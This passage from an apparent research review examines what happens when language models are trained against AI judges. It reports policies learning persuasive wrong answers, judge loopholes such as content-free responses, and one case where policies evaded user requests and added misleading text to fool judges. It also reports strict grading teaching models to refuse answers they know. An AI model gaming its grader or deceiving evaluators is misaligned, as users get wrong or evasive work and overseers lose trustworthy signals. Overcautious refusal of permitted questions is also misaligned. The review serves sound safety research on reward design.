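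The critics repeated one of the story experiments with the full text, a newer policy and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no reward hacking. When they kept the newer setup but cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, and they still found no reward hacking. They didn't repeat the human grading or retrain the programming model. Given the critique, the original study is weak evidence about ordinary training, but the large gain from restoring the story shows that results depend heavily on whether the judge and the policy have the information they need.

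### A model that grades its own answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tests AI judges on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with whole-number answers. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B was both the policy and the judge. In each round of training, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then graded them from the question, the working and the final answer, without a reference answer. Its grading instructions were to be strict and to solve the problem independently.

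The training algorithm paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and made the model more likely to give the accepted one. After two rounds, Zhou compared the model's answers to 1,319 new questions with the true answers, which the training had not used.

The judge accepted 71.6% of the answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy barely changed.

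A rise in acceptance could mean that the judge had become more lenient as the shared model changed. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained model grade answers from before and after training on a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed after training had tidy working and faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than those that had passed before, so length doesn't explain the increase.

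None of the test questions had appeared in training, so the policy had learned a general way of writing wrong answers that the judge accepts. This fits Yue and Vance's evidence that the form of an answer carries over to new questions far more readily than individual facts do.

### Where the gap comes from

Without a reference, t and f are the shares of all correct and all wrong answers that the judge accepts. If a is the policy's accuracy, then

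share accepted = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Before training, a was 0.209, t was 0.964 and f was 0.651, which gives

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

Out of 100 answers, the judge accepted about 20 correct ones and about 51 wrong ones. Subtracting a from the share accepted gives the gap between acceptance and accuracy:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

The first part is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. The gap was 0.507 before training. If the judge accepted every answer, f and t would both be 1 and the gap would reach its maximum of 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. The gap can therefore be as large as 0.8 for a policy that answers 20% of the questions correctly, but at most 0.1 for one that answers 90% correctly.

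This limit follows from the definitions and holds for any judge, although Zhou presents it as a falsifiable prediction. The finding is that training brought the gap to 0.735, close to the limit of about 0.8. More than two-thirds of that gap existed before training because the judge was already lenient.

Training changed f, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, much more than t, the share of correct answers it accepted. In one of the three runs, f rose from 0.651 to 0.906, while t stayed at about 0.96. Discrimination, the difference between t and f, therefore fell from 31 points to 6, and the reward barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

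### How far the result reaches

In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded the policy for matching the true answers and kept everything else the same. The judge's acceptance didn't rise, so the judge's reward had caused the rise in the main experiment. But accuracy improved by only 3 percentage points, so the policy learned little even from a perfect reward in so short a training run. The flat accuracy in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence that a policy can't learn mathematics from a judge's reward. The main experiment's stronger result is that the judge accepted more wrong answers as training went on.

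Zhou had also deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning and requiring a short, structured answer. When the models could reason first, they answered 76–88% of the questions correctly, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the policy started at 89% accuracy and the judge accepted slightly too few answers.

The gap can be small because the policy makes few errors, even if the judge misses many of them. In one run with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers. The same judge could do more harm on questions the policy often got wrong. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. With reasoning turned off and acting as its own judge, Qwen3-14B accepted 92% of its answers after training, while its accuracy was 39%.

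Zhou got mixed results with another model family, in five runs that used Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the false-accept rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, acceptance didn't rise. The inflation was also weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, a stricter judge that at first accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

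All these models are small by current standards. The largest has less than half as many parameters as the Qwen3 32B judge used for *Olmo 3*.

### Other judges make the same mistakes

Zhou had other models grade the answers that Qwen3-4B wrote before and after training, because a different judge would catch the errors if the policy had only learned the quirks of its own judge. The last row gives the results for a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma that accepts an answer only if all three do. The figures come from the run with the smallest effect.

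| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% | 31 points | 6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 27 points | 8 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 36 points | 10 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 38 points | 17 points |
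| Panel of three | 44% | 55% | 31 points | 9 points |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, even though the policy had trained only on its own verdicts. Qwen3-14B lost the least ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, but still lost more than half of it.

A panel that requires unanimity works well when its members make different mistakes. If the three judges had erred independently, they would all have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the wrong answers after training. They actually all accepted 55%, barely below the 57% that Llama accepted alone. Zhou attributes this to all three judges responding to how plausible an answer looks, so making an answer look more plausible makes each judge more likely to accept it. After training, the panel accepted 255 answers where it had not accepted the earlier one, and in 117 of these cases, no judge had accepted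 the earlier answer.

Using the panel during training made the problem worse. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no role in that training, rose from 56% to 85%.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* compares 12 combinations of judge and policy. The better a judge was at ranking correct answers above wrong ones before training, the less deeply the policy ended up fooling it (a correlation of −0.69). The judge's lead in ability over the policy didn't reliably predict how soon the policy began to fool it. With only 12 combinations, the study can't fully separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of its lead over the policy.

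In Zhou's experiments, commit-first grading, in which the judge must write down its own answer first, largely solved the problem, but just telling the judge to recompute the answer did not.

### Choosing among 16 programs

A developer can also optimize against a judge without training, by generating many answers and keeping one that the judge accepts. Zhou tried this with 120 recent programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them itself. Hidden tests showed which programs worked.

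With one program per problem, the judge accepted about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed the tests. With 16 programs to choose from, it accepted about 88% of the selected programs, but only 29% passed. Given enough attempts, the judge will usually accept at least one program, whether or not it works. Selection also can't help when none of the 16 programs is correct.

A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap between acceptance and test results from 0.59 to 0.38. For some judges, the wording of the prompt mattered more than size. On the same 1,920 programs, Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of −0.11 with a strict prompt, because it rejected nearly everything, and 0.72 with a more lenient one, because it accepted bad programs. With either prompt, it was poor at telling good individual programs from bad ones, with a discrimination of no more than 10 points.

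### When answers do become more correct

Other experiments show that reference-free grading can make answers much more correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used the same school mathematics problems as Zhou but let the policy write out its reasoning. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, graded its own solutions. It was given each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and its reward depended on the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did when the researchers rewarded correct answers instead.

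They then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. The reasoning became formulaic, presenting the answer as the only logical conclusion or repeating it many times. Correct answers were probably the easiest way to earn a "Yes" at first. Once most answers were right, the policy could raise its reward further mainly by making the judge more confident.

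The collapse also shows why Zhou's bound is only limited reassurance. A policy with 90% accuracy can have a gap of at most 0.1, but the possible gap grows if training lowers that accuracy.

A panel of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Giving the judge the correct answers to 1% of the questions prevented it, with a slight loss of accuracy. A developer can also stop training before the decline, but needs some correct answers to see when it starts.

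*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. In one task, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 (7 × 3 − 2). Qwen 2.5 7B judged its own answers during training, using four different judging prompts. With three of them, the model eventually found ways to get wrong answers accepted. With the most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, much as it did when a program checked the answers.

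This result shows that a reference-free judge can work well, but the researchers had refined the prompt to reduce false accepts. They found which prompts had failed by using a program that could check whether answers were correct. A developer working on open-ended questions has no such program.

In another experiment, the policy solved integrals and GPT-4o judged the solutions. GPT-4o solved 42% of the problems in a qualifying exam for a university integration contest, while the policy, a small model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, solved 50% before this training and 67% afterwards. The policy could improve under a judge that solved fewer problems because a judge can check a proposed integral by differentiating it, which is usually much easier than finding it. The judge's competence ceiling therefore depends on what it can check, which for integrals is well beyond what it can solve.

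The gains were smaller when Qwen 2.5 7B wrote its own practice problems and graded its own solutions. Its score on the exam rose to 43%, which the researchers describe as an 8% improvement. The exam has 20 problems, so the model solved fewer than two more on average. Performance then levelled off, and the researchers think this was probably because the judge didn't improve. On simpler integrals, the judge's false-accept rate started at around 10% and rose gradually during training.

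The GPT-4o experiment ended because of its cost, while the policy was still improving, so it can't show whether more training would have led to a collapse like the one in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment.

### Judges that reason before grading

Many newer judges write out their reasoning before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes them safer to train against. The study used general user requests, which have no answer key, so it treated the scores of a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the ground truth. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate those scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, and then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

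The table shows how closely the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers (1 is full agreement, 0 is chance level) and what happened when policies trained on the judges' scores.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | The policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
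| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning but no examples of the strong model's reasoning | 0.86 | Failed to reach a high level |

How closely a judge agreed with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, on fixed answers didn't predict the outcome of training against it. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed most closely, but policies trained against it still showed the usual decline, in which the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's fall. Among judges without reasoning, using a larger one only delayed the decline.

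When the researchers read answers from the policies trained with reasoning judges, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the judge. These policies had seemed to avoid the decline because their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose quickly after slow progress for 700 to 1,000 steps. In all of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected from one policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, the policy avoided doing what the user asked and added misleading text that made this look like the right response.

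The deception worked on judges that were not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, this small policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A policy trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. The researchers had written their judge's prompt to resist manipulation, but that did not prevent the deception. Further changes aimed at this trick also failed when tested with gpt-oss-120b.

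The successful reasoning judges had all learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. Judges trained to reason without those examples led to the usual decline. One likely explanation is that a judge that imitates a stronger model's reasoning also picks up some of its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the smaller judge can fool the larger one too. If Liu and colleagues had relied on scores from gpt-oss-120b alone, they would have reported that reasoning judges had solved the problem, which is why a stronger AI judge is a poor substitute for a held-out check.

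### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A judge can be fooled even when it has a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that even leading models given the correct answer sometimes accepted responses with no real content.

Most judges have several such weaknesses, and a policy may never find some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict which one a policy will exploit first. Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewards for a trick is

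256 × share of answers that use it × share of those that the judge accepts

The researchers call this the trick's exposure. They tested it on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges that had reference answers. The tricks were 14 known kinds of response that contain no solution, such as a bare claim to be correct. The untrained policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to use each one occasionally.

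The policy began to exploit a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it started with the trick that had the highest exposure, but in only 6 was this also the trick the judge accepted most often. In one further test, the judge accepted one trick 61% of the time and another 90% of the time, but the policy exploited the first, which it had initially produced at least 3.6 times as often. The judge's overall accuracy was also a poor predictor of exploitation. On hard questions, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

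Exploitation occurred only on hard questions, because a trick that fools the judge gets a larger advantage when few other answers are rewarded. If one of eight answers scores 1 and the others score 0, its advantage over the group average is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. If five other answers also score 1, its advantage is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. By the researchers' measure, which also accounts for the spread of scores, an accepted trick counted about 2.6 times as much on the hard questions. Training therefore pushes a policy hardest toward finding the judge's weaknesses when the policy is working at the edge of its ability.

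Blocking a known weakness may not help for long. When the researchers blocked the first trick a policy had exploited, the policy switched to another within 10 to 20 more steps. Exposure correctly predicted the first trick in three of the four runs with a blocked trick, but it doesn't predict later ones. Once the first trick dominates, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it.

The experiment planted its tricks in one small policy, and the control runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Persuasive wrong answers don't have to be planted, because policies write them whenever they fail at a question. Zhou estimates the risk before training with a similar product, the share of answers that are wrong times the judge's false-accept rate. For Qwen3-4B with its reasoning turned off, this is 0.791 × 0.651, so about half of its answers were both wrong and accepted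 before training began.

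## What does a trained model take over from its judge?

If the judge's competence replaces the reference author's, a policy should learn some of what its judge knows and share the judge's gaps. Yue and Vance tested this in 814 training runs on short factual questions. Very little of the judges' knowledge carried over to questions outside the training set, but a judge's tendency to reject answers to certain kinds of question did carry over, even when the judge and the policy both knew the answers.

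### Learning when to say "I don't know"

The policies were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each run trained a policy on 750 questions from TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open and tested it on about 750 others. An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the probability of acceptance was above 0.5.

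One grader, the answer key, was a program that compared each answer with stored correct ones. Five judges about the same size as the policies graded without a reference answer, as did Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model. Another judge was given the reference answer.

One grader used the policy's own majority vote and had no outside knowledge. Before training, the policy answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, training rewarded that answer as if it were correct. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know."

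The table shows how Llama did on new PopQA questions after training with different graders. The true reward applies the same scoring rule to the answers' actual correctness, scaled so that 100 means every answer is right. The last column gives the share of capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, that Llama knew before training and refused to name afterwards.

| Grader | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | True reward | Former-state capitals refused |
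|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 79% | 11% | 10% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Sonnet, no reference | 81% | 12% | 7% | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with the reference | 80% | 9% | 11% | 85.9 | 0% |
| Llama's own vote | 73% | 7% | 20% | 82.9 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, threshold 0.50 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, threshold 0.80 | 68% | 6% | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, threshold 0.94 | 50% | 2% | 48% | 74.3 | 88% |
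| Qwen3.5-9B, threshold 0.98 | 38% | 0.4% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |

### What a low threshold costs

At a threshold of 0.50, the Qwen judge accepted so many wrong answers that Llama almost never said "I don't know". Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when the answer key replaced the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 31 and 10.

The policies also memorised wrong answers that their judge had accepted, but only for the questions they were trained on. On those questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions.

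The result was even clearer with an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula that no policy could guess. After a policy was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is the chance level.

This is consistent with Zhou's finding that persuasive wrong answers carry over to new questions, because a model can write a neat-looking solution to any sum, whereas a wrong date fits only one question. Yue and Vance also found that when a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

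### What a high threshold costs

Raising the threshold removed most of the wrong answers, but it also led Llama to refuse whole kinds of question. One test covered 270 capitals of former states, none of which appeared in the training questions. Before training, Llama could name 187 of them. After training with the Qwen judge at a threshold of 0.98, it refused to name 98% of those 187, but still named almost all the capitals of present-day states.

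The training set contained only 17 questions about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers.

The scoring rule explains why rejecting a correct answer teaches refusal. Suppose the policy answers a question about Austria-Hungary eight times, giving "Vienna" seven times and "I don't know" once. If the judge rejects "Vienna", each of those answers scores 0 and the refusal scores 0.5, so the average is 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625. The refusal's advantage is then 0.4375, and each correct answer's is −0.0625. The policy can recognise other questions about former states from their wording, so it can refuse those too.

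To confirm that these few verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance replaced the live judge with a fixed record of another judge's rejections, then changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers. When none of the 12 was rejected, Llama refused 31% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly. Its refusals rose to 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all 12 were. For Qwen2.5-7B, refusals rose from 15% with none rejected to 76% with all 12 rejected.

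A more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key, gave the same result. Llama refused 5% of the questions about these capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them. It said "I don't know" to 8% of the ordinary test questions in the first case and 6% in the second, so a developer watching the overall refusal rate would not have noticed the loss.

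Llama could still name most of the capitals it had refused to give. With "I don't know" blocked as a response, policies trained with four strict judges named the right capital for 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the questions they had refused to answer.

In a check on TriviaQA, the Qwen judge could itself answer 67–81% of the questions on which it had rejected a correct answer at its strictest setting, so most of these rejections did not come from a lack of knowledge. It was less confident in these answers than in others, so they fell below the high threshold. A policy can therefore lose correct answers even to questions the judge can answer.

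### Why a panel doesn't help

As in Zhou's experiments, the judges tended to make the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Yue and Vance trained policies with a majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers. The panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 crucial answers, and the policies refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known.

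The panel was still better than its members at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Its overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because the errors that mattered were in one small group of questions. A more lenient panel would have rejected only two or four of the 12 answers, but the researchers didn't train a policy with it.

### How much knowledge reaches new questions

A knowledgeable grader might teach a policy which of its own answers to trust. To test this, Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained policy following a simple rule. The untrained policy answers every question 32 times and says "I don't know" to the questions on which the fewest of its answers agree, refusing as many questions as the trained policy does.

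Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than this rule on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 1.0 higher, but both leads are within the margin of error. Training mainly taught the policy to do in one attempt what it could already do with 32 attempts and a vote.

The policies corrected very few answers. With these three graders, 1.5 to 2.0 answers per 100 changed from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5 changed from right to wrong. Some answers also changed when the grader was the policy's own vote, which supplies no facts. Allowing for those changes, the graders' knowledge added about one corrected answer per 100 new questions.

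A knowledgeable grader helps more than that figure shows. Policies trained with Sonnet as the grader earned 2.0 points more than those trained on their own vote. Less than half of this lead came from corrected answers, and most of the rest came from better choosing which answers to withhold.

Across six combinations of policy and question collection, training on the policy's own vote scored only 0.2 points lower on average than training on the answer key. But the key was poor on NQ-open, where it rejected 37–39% of correct answers because they didn't match its short references. Llama trained with that key refused 70% of new questions and ended below its untrained level, and Qwen refused every question in four of six runs. On the other two collections, the vote was 0.2 to 3.4 points behind the key.

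The largest deficit was for Qwen on TriviaQA, where the policy was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its 32 answers agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded many errors. Requiring 27 matching answers eliminated the deficit, but a developer needs some questions with known answers to find the right threshold.

### The policy's range as a separate limit

Yue and Vance explain these results by noting that the reward can only reinforce answers the policy already gives, and that the grader isn't available when the model answers a new question. Training is therefore also limited by the policy's range, meaning the answers it produces often enough for training to reward them, and may reach this limit before the one set by the judge's competence.

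Suppose a policy finds the two-weighing procedure for the coin puzzle once in 1,000 attempts. A group of eight answers then has about a 0.8% chance (1 − 0.999⁸) of containing it. In the other 99.2% of groups, even a perfect judge has no such answer to reward, whether grading is strict or tolerant.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this limit on competition mathematics. They gave five models, each with seven to eight billion parameters, 256 attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once. Ordinary reinforcement learning often made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but it lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. The rewards came from checking the models' answers against the correct ones, so a judge's lack of competence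 can't explain the result.

The researchers then ran three rounds in which they picked 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and resumed reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models. Training a policy directly on a reference answer can widen the range of answers it can write in the same way, but having a judge compare its answers with the reference does not.

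*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* shows the difference between making better use of a model's existing abilities and extending them. After 50 training steps with a reference-free judge, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose by 23 percentage points when it picked its words partly at random. When it always picked the most probable word, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the partly random answers more like those the policy gave when it always picked the most probable word.

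Researchers disagree about how firm this limit is. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard training can't produce answers whose initial probability is exactly zero, but the practical effect depends on the model, the task and the length of training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the ProRL study, which argues that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the original model failed even with extensive sampling. Early success on easier problems may supply steps that the model can later combine.

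### Why reasoning may differ from recall

What a model learns from a grader may generalize more in reasoning than in recall, because a method learned on one mathematics problem can solve others, while knowing one country's capital doesn't help the model name another's.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics twice, once with the answer key and once with its own majority vote. They tested it on 500 other problems, with 64 attempts at each. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single attempt rose by 26.2 percentage points with the key and 23.7 with the vote. The accuracy of the most common answer among the 64 rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with the key, but only to 77.2% with the vote.

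The key's advantage of about seven points suggests that a model can learn more from correct grading in mathematics than the one answer in 100 that Yue and Vance found in recall, though it comes from one model and very short training. Even when trained on the vote, the policy learned something beyond its initial majority answers. Among the hardest test problems, the majority answer was wrong on 66 at first, and it was correct on 13 of these after training on other problems.

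To explain why wrong votes did so little harm, Wilson and colleagues looked at the direction each reward pushed the model's weights. Each update combines many questions, so errors that push in unrelated directions largely cancel. A hundred such errors together have only about 10 times the effect of one, compared with 100 times if they all push the same way.

They compared each reward's overall direction with that of the answer key, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Flipping 20% of the key's verdicts at random left the value at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that took the reward from long correct answers and gave it to short wrong ones reduced the value to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the value fell to −0.13, which means the reward pushed away from the correct direction. For the majority vote, the value was within the margin of error of 1 on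 all five models tested.

This agrees with the results for former states, where a few rejections had a large effect because they all concerned the same kind of question. It also fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that systematic false accepts do more harm than random errors.

A model's own votes can only partly replace a judge. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards based on agreement among a model's own answers or on its confidence. Such rewards strengthen the answers the model already prefers, so they work only when its confidence goes with correctness. In the main experiments, every method first improved the model and then made it worse. Training on small, specialised sets of questions avoided this decline.

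Votes from other models can help a weak policy. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a small policy gained 1.5 percentage points on a mathematics test when it trained on solutions that matched its own majority answer, and 4.5 points when it trained on solutions that matched a consensus of other models. A policy of seven billion parameters gained slightly more from its own majority answer (9.0 points) than from the consensus (8.5 points).

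Voting is also harder to apply to expert work, because two good legal opinions or treatment plans rarely match word for word, which leaves few identical answers to count. Such work seldom rewards "I don't know", the option that made refusal so easy to learn in the factual experiment. Yue and Vance tried to extend their study to open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections there didn't concentrate on particular categories, so the researchers couldn't test whether the rejections would spread.

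The training method may also have preserved the policies' knowledge, because it penalized moving far from the untrained model. Without that penalty, 22–94% of the answers to new questions changed, and in two runs with a lenient judge, Llama's accuracy fell by about half.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of obtaining a judge's verdicts on open-ended work. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, using a weaker and a stronger judge. They evaluated each policy on two tests per field, for 16 comparisons in total.

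In one experiment, the judge gave each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Training with the ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b. Yet this judge's true-or-false verdicts agreed better than its ratings with a consensus of three stronger models.

The likely reason is that ratings separate answers that would otherwise tie. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the reward doesn't indicate which answer in each tied pair is better. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting.

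The result is only suggestive. With gpt-oss-20b, most differences between the trained policies were under one percentage point. The accuracy figures are also hard to compare, because a rating one point from the consensus loses only a tenth of the credit, while a wrong true-or-false verdict loses all of it.

In 12 of the 16 comparisons, policies did best when the judge gave its verdict before its explanation. Compared with explaining first, this order made the judge accept more criteria that the answer met, but also more that it didn't meet. Asking the judge to grade all the criteria at once usually made it less accurate, and this time the policies tended to be worse as well.

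A judge's accuracy is therefore an incomplete guide to its value in training. But Zhang and colleagues measured that value by the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the trained policies. Liu and colleagues found that policies can learn to deceive gpt-oss-120b, and Zhang and colleagues had no separate test of correctness to rule this out.

They also had judges pick the best of several answers from a policy without further training. The judges saw the rubric. With four answers to choose from, the chosen one scored 7.8 points higher on average than a single answer, and with 40 it scored 17.2 points higher, while the average quality of all the answers stayed about the same. These policies could already write much better answers than they usually did, so on open-ended questions like these, a judge that recognises good answers may be able to improve a policy considerably before reaching the limit of what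 the policy can already write.

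## Can a judge accept better answers without accepting persuasive wrong ones?

A judge that departs from the reference needs another basis for its verdict, and often relies on whether the answer looks right. Researchers have tried to give it a more reliable basis, for example by making it solve the question first or by having a computer check a proof. Each design accepts some answers that are better than the reference, but is then limited by something other than the reference author.

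### Answering before grading

In commit-first grading, the judge can see the answer but must write down its own before comparing the two, and it accepts only if they match. Zhou tested this on a sample of 128 school mathematics questions, with answers that Qwen3-4B had learned to make convincing. The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself and reject if uncertain, but only 1.2% when it had to commit first. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, committing first raised discrimination from 8 to 91 points.

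A stricter variant hides the answer while the judge solves the question. Across all 1,319 test questions, this blind judge accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones, and the policy's training made no difference to these rates.

A judge that accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. It therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it fails on those questions:

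false-accept rate ≤ 1 − s

Here s is the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge was 93% accurate, so the bound is 0.07. The measured rate of 0.012 is lower because two wrong answers to the same sum are rarely the same.

The bound assumes that the judge reaches its own answer independently of the one it is grading. It also requires exact matching, which works for a number but not for an essay. The judge's overall accuracy can't be substituted for s, because the questions the policy gets wrong are probably harder than average for the judge too. The judge with the ordinary prompt had a false-accept rate ten times the bound. Either it didn't solve the problems as instructed, or the answers it was grading influenced its solutions.

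Zhou also used the blind variant as a training reward. In three runs with Qwen3-4B as the policy, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the inflation seen with direct scoring didn't occur. In three more runs, with Gemma 3 12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind judge, the false-accept rate stayed at about 0.5%.

Accuracy stayed about the same in all these runs. Even rewarding the true answers had raised it only slightly in such short training. The result therefore shows that the blind judge's reward resists inflation, but not that training on it can improve a policy much.

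The conditions also favoured the judge. The judge and the policy were the same model, but the policy had to answer without reasoning and got most of the questions wrong, while the judge could solve most of them. In the Gemma runs, the blind judge could reason and write up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), while the judge that scored answers directly had only 256. Some of the blind judge's advantage may therefore come from having more tokens for reasoning.

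### The judge becomes the reference author

Commit-first grading is in effect strict grading against a reference answer that the judge writes. Suppose a policy solves 80 of 100 questions, and the judge solves 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The judge then accepts 60 of the policy's 80 correct answers and rejects the other 20, a false-reject rate of 25%.

On the 20 questions that neither can solve, s is zero, so the bound is 1 and gives no protection. The judge accepts a wrong answer to these questions whenever both have made the same mistake, as versions of the same model often do.

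The 20 rejected answers also show how training fails when a policy becomes more capable than its judge. On those questions, the judge's answer acts like a wrong reference, so the policy either learns nothing or moves towards the judge's mistake.

A judge that must commit to its own answer first also loses its advantage on problems where checking is easier than solving. It could accept 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051 only if it had already found them itself. In the experiment by Simonds and colleagues, GPT-4o would probably have rejected many correct solutions if it had needed to solve each integral first.

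Open-ended answers rarely match exactly. Zhou's programming test, in which a judge helps to pick one of 16 programs, suggests what happens then. The judge sketched its own algorithm, then scored each program. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, this reduced the gap between acceptance and test results from 0.38 to 0.23. With the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

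Qwen3-14B did no better than the 8B model, and asking for a complete program instead of a sketch changed little. So without exact matching, even a fairly capable judge accepted many programs that didn't work. Zhou leaves the extension to open-ended answers for future work, which might have the judge commit to a rubric or a set of tests.

### A reference as partial evidence

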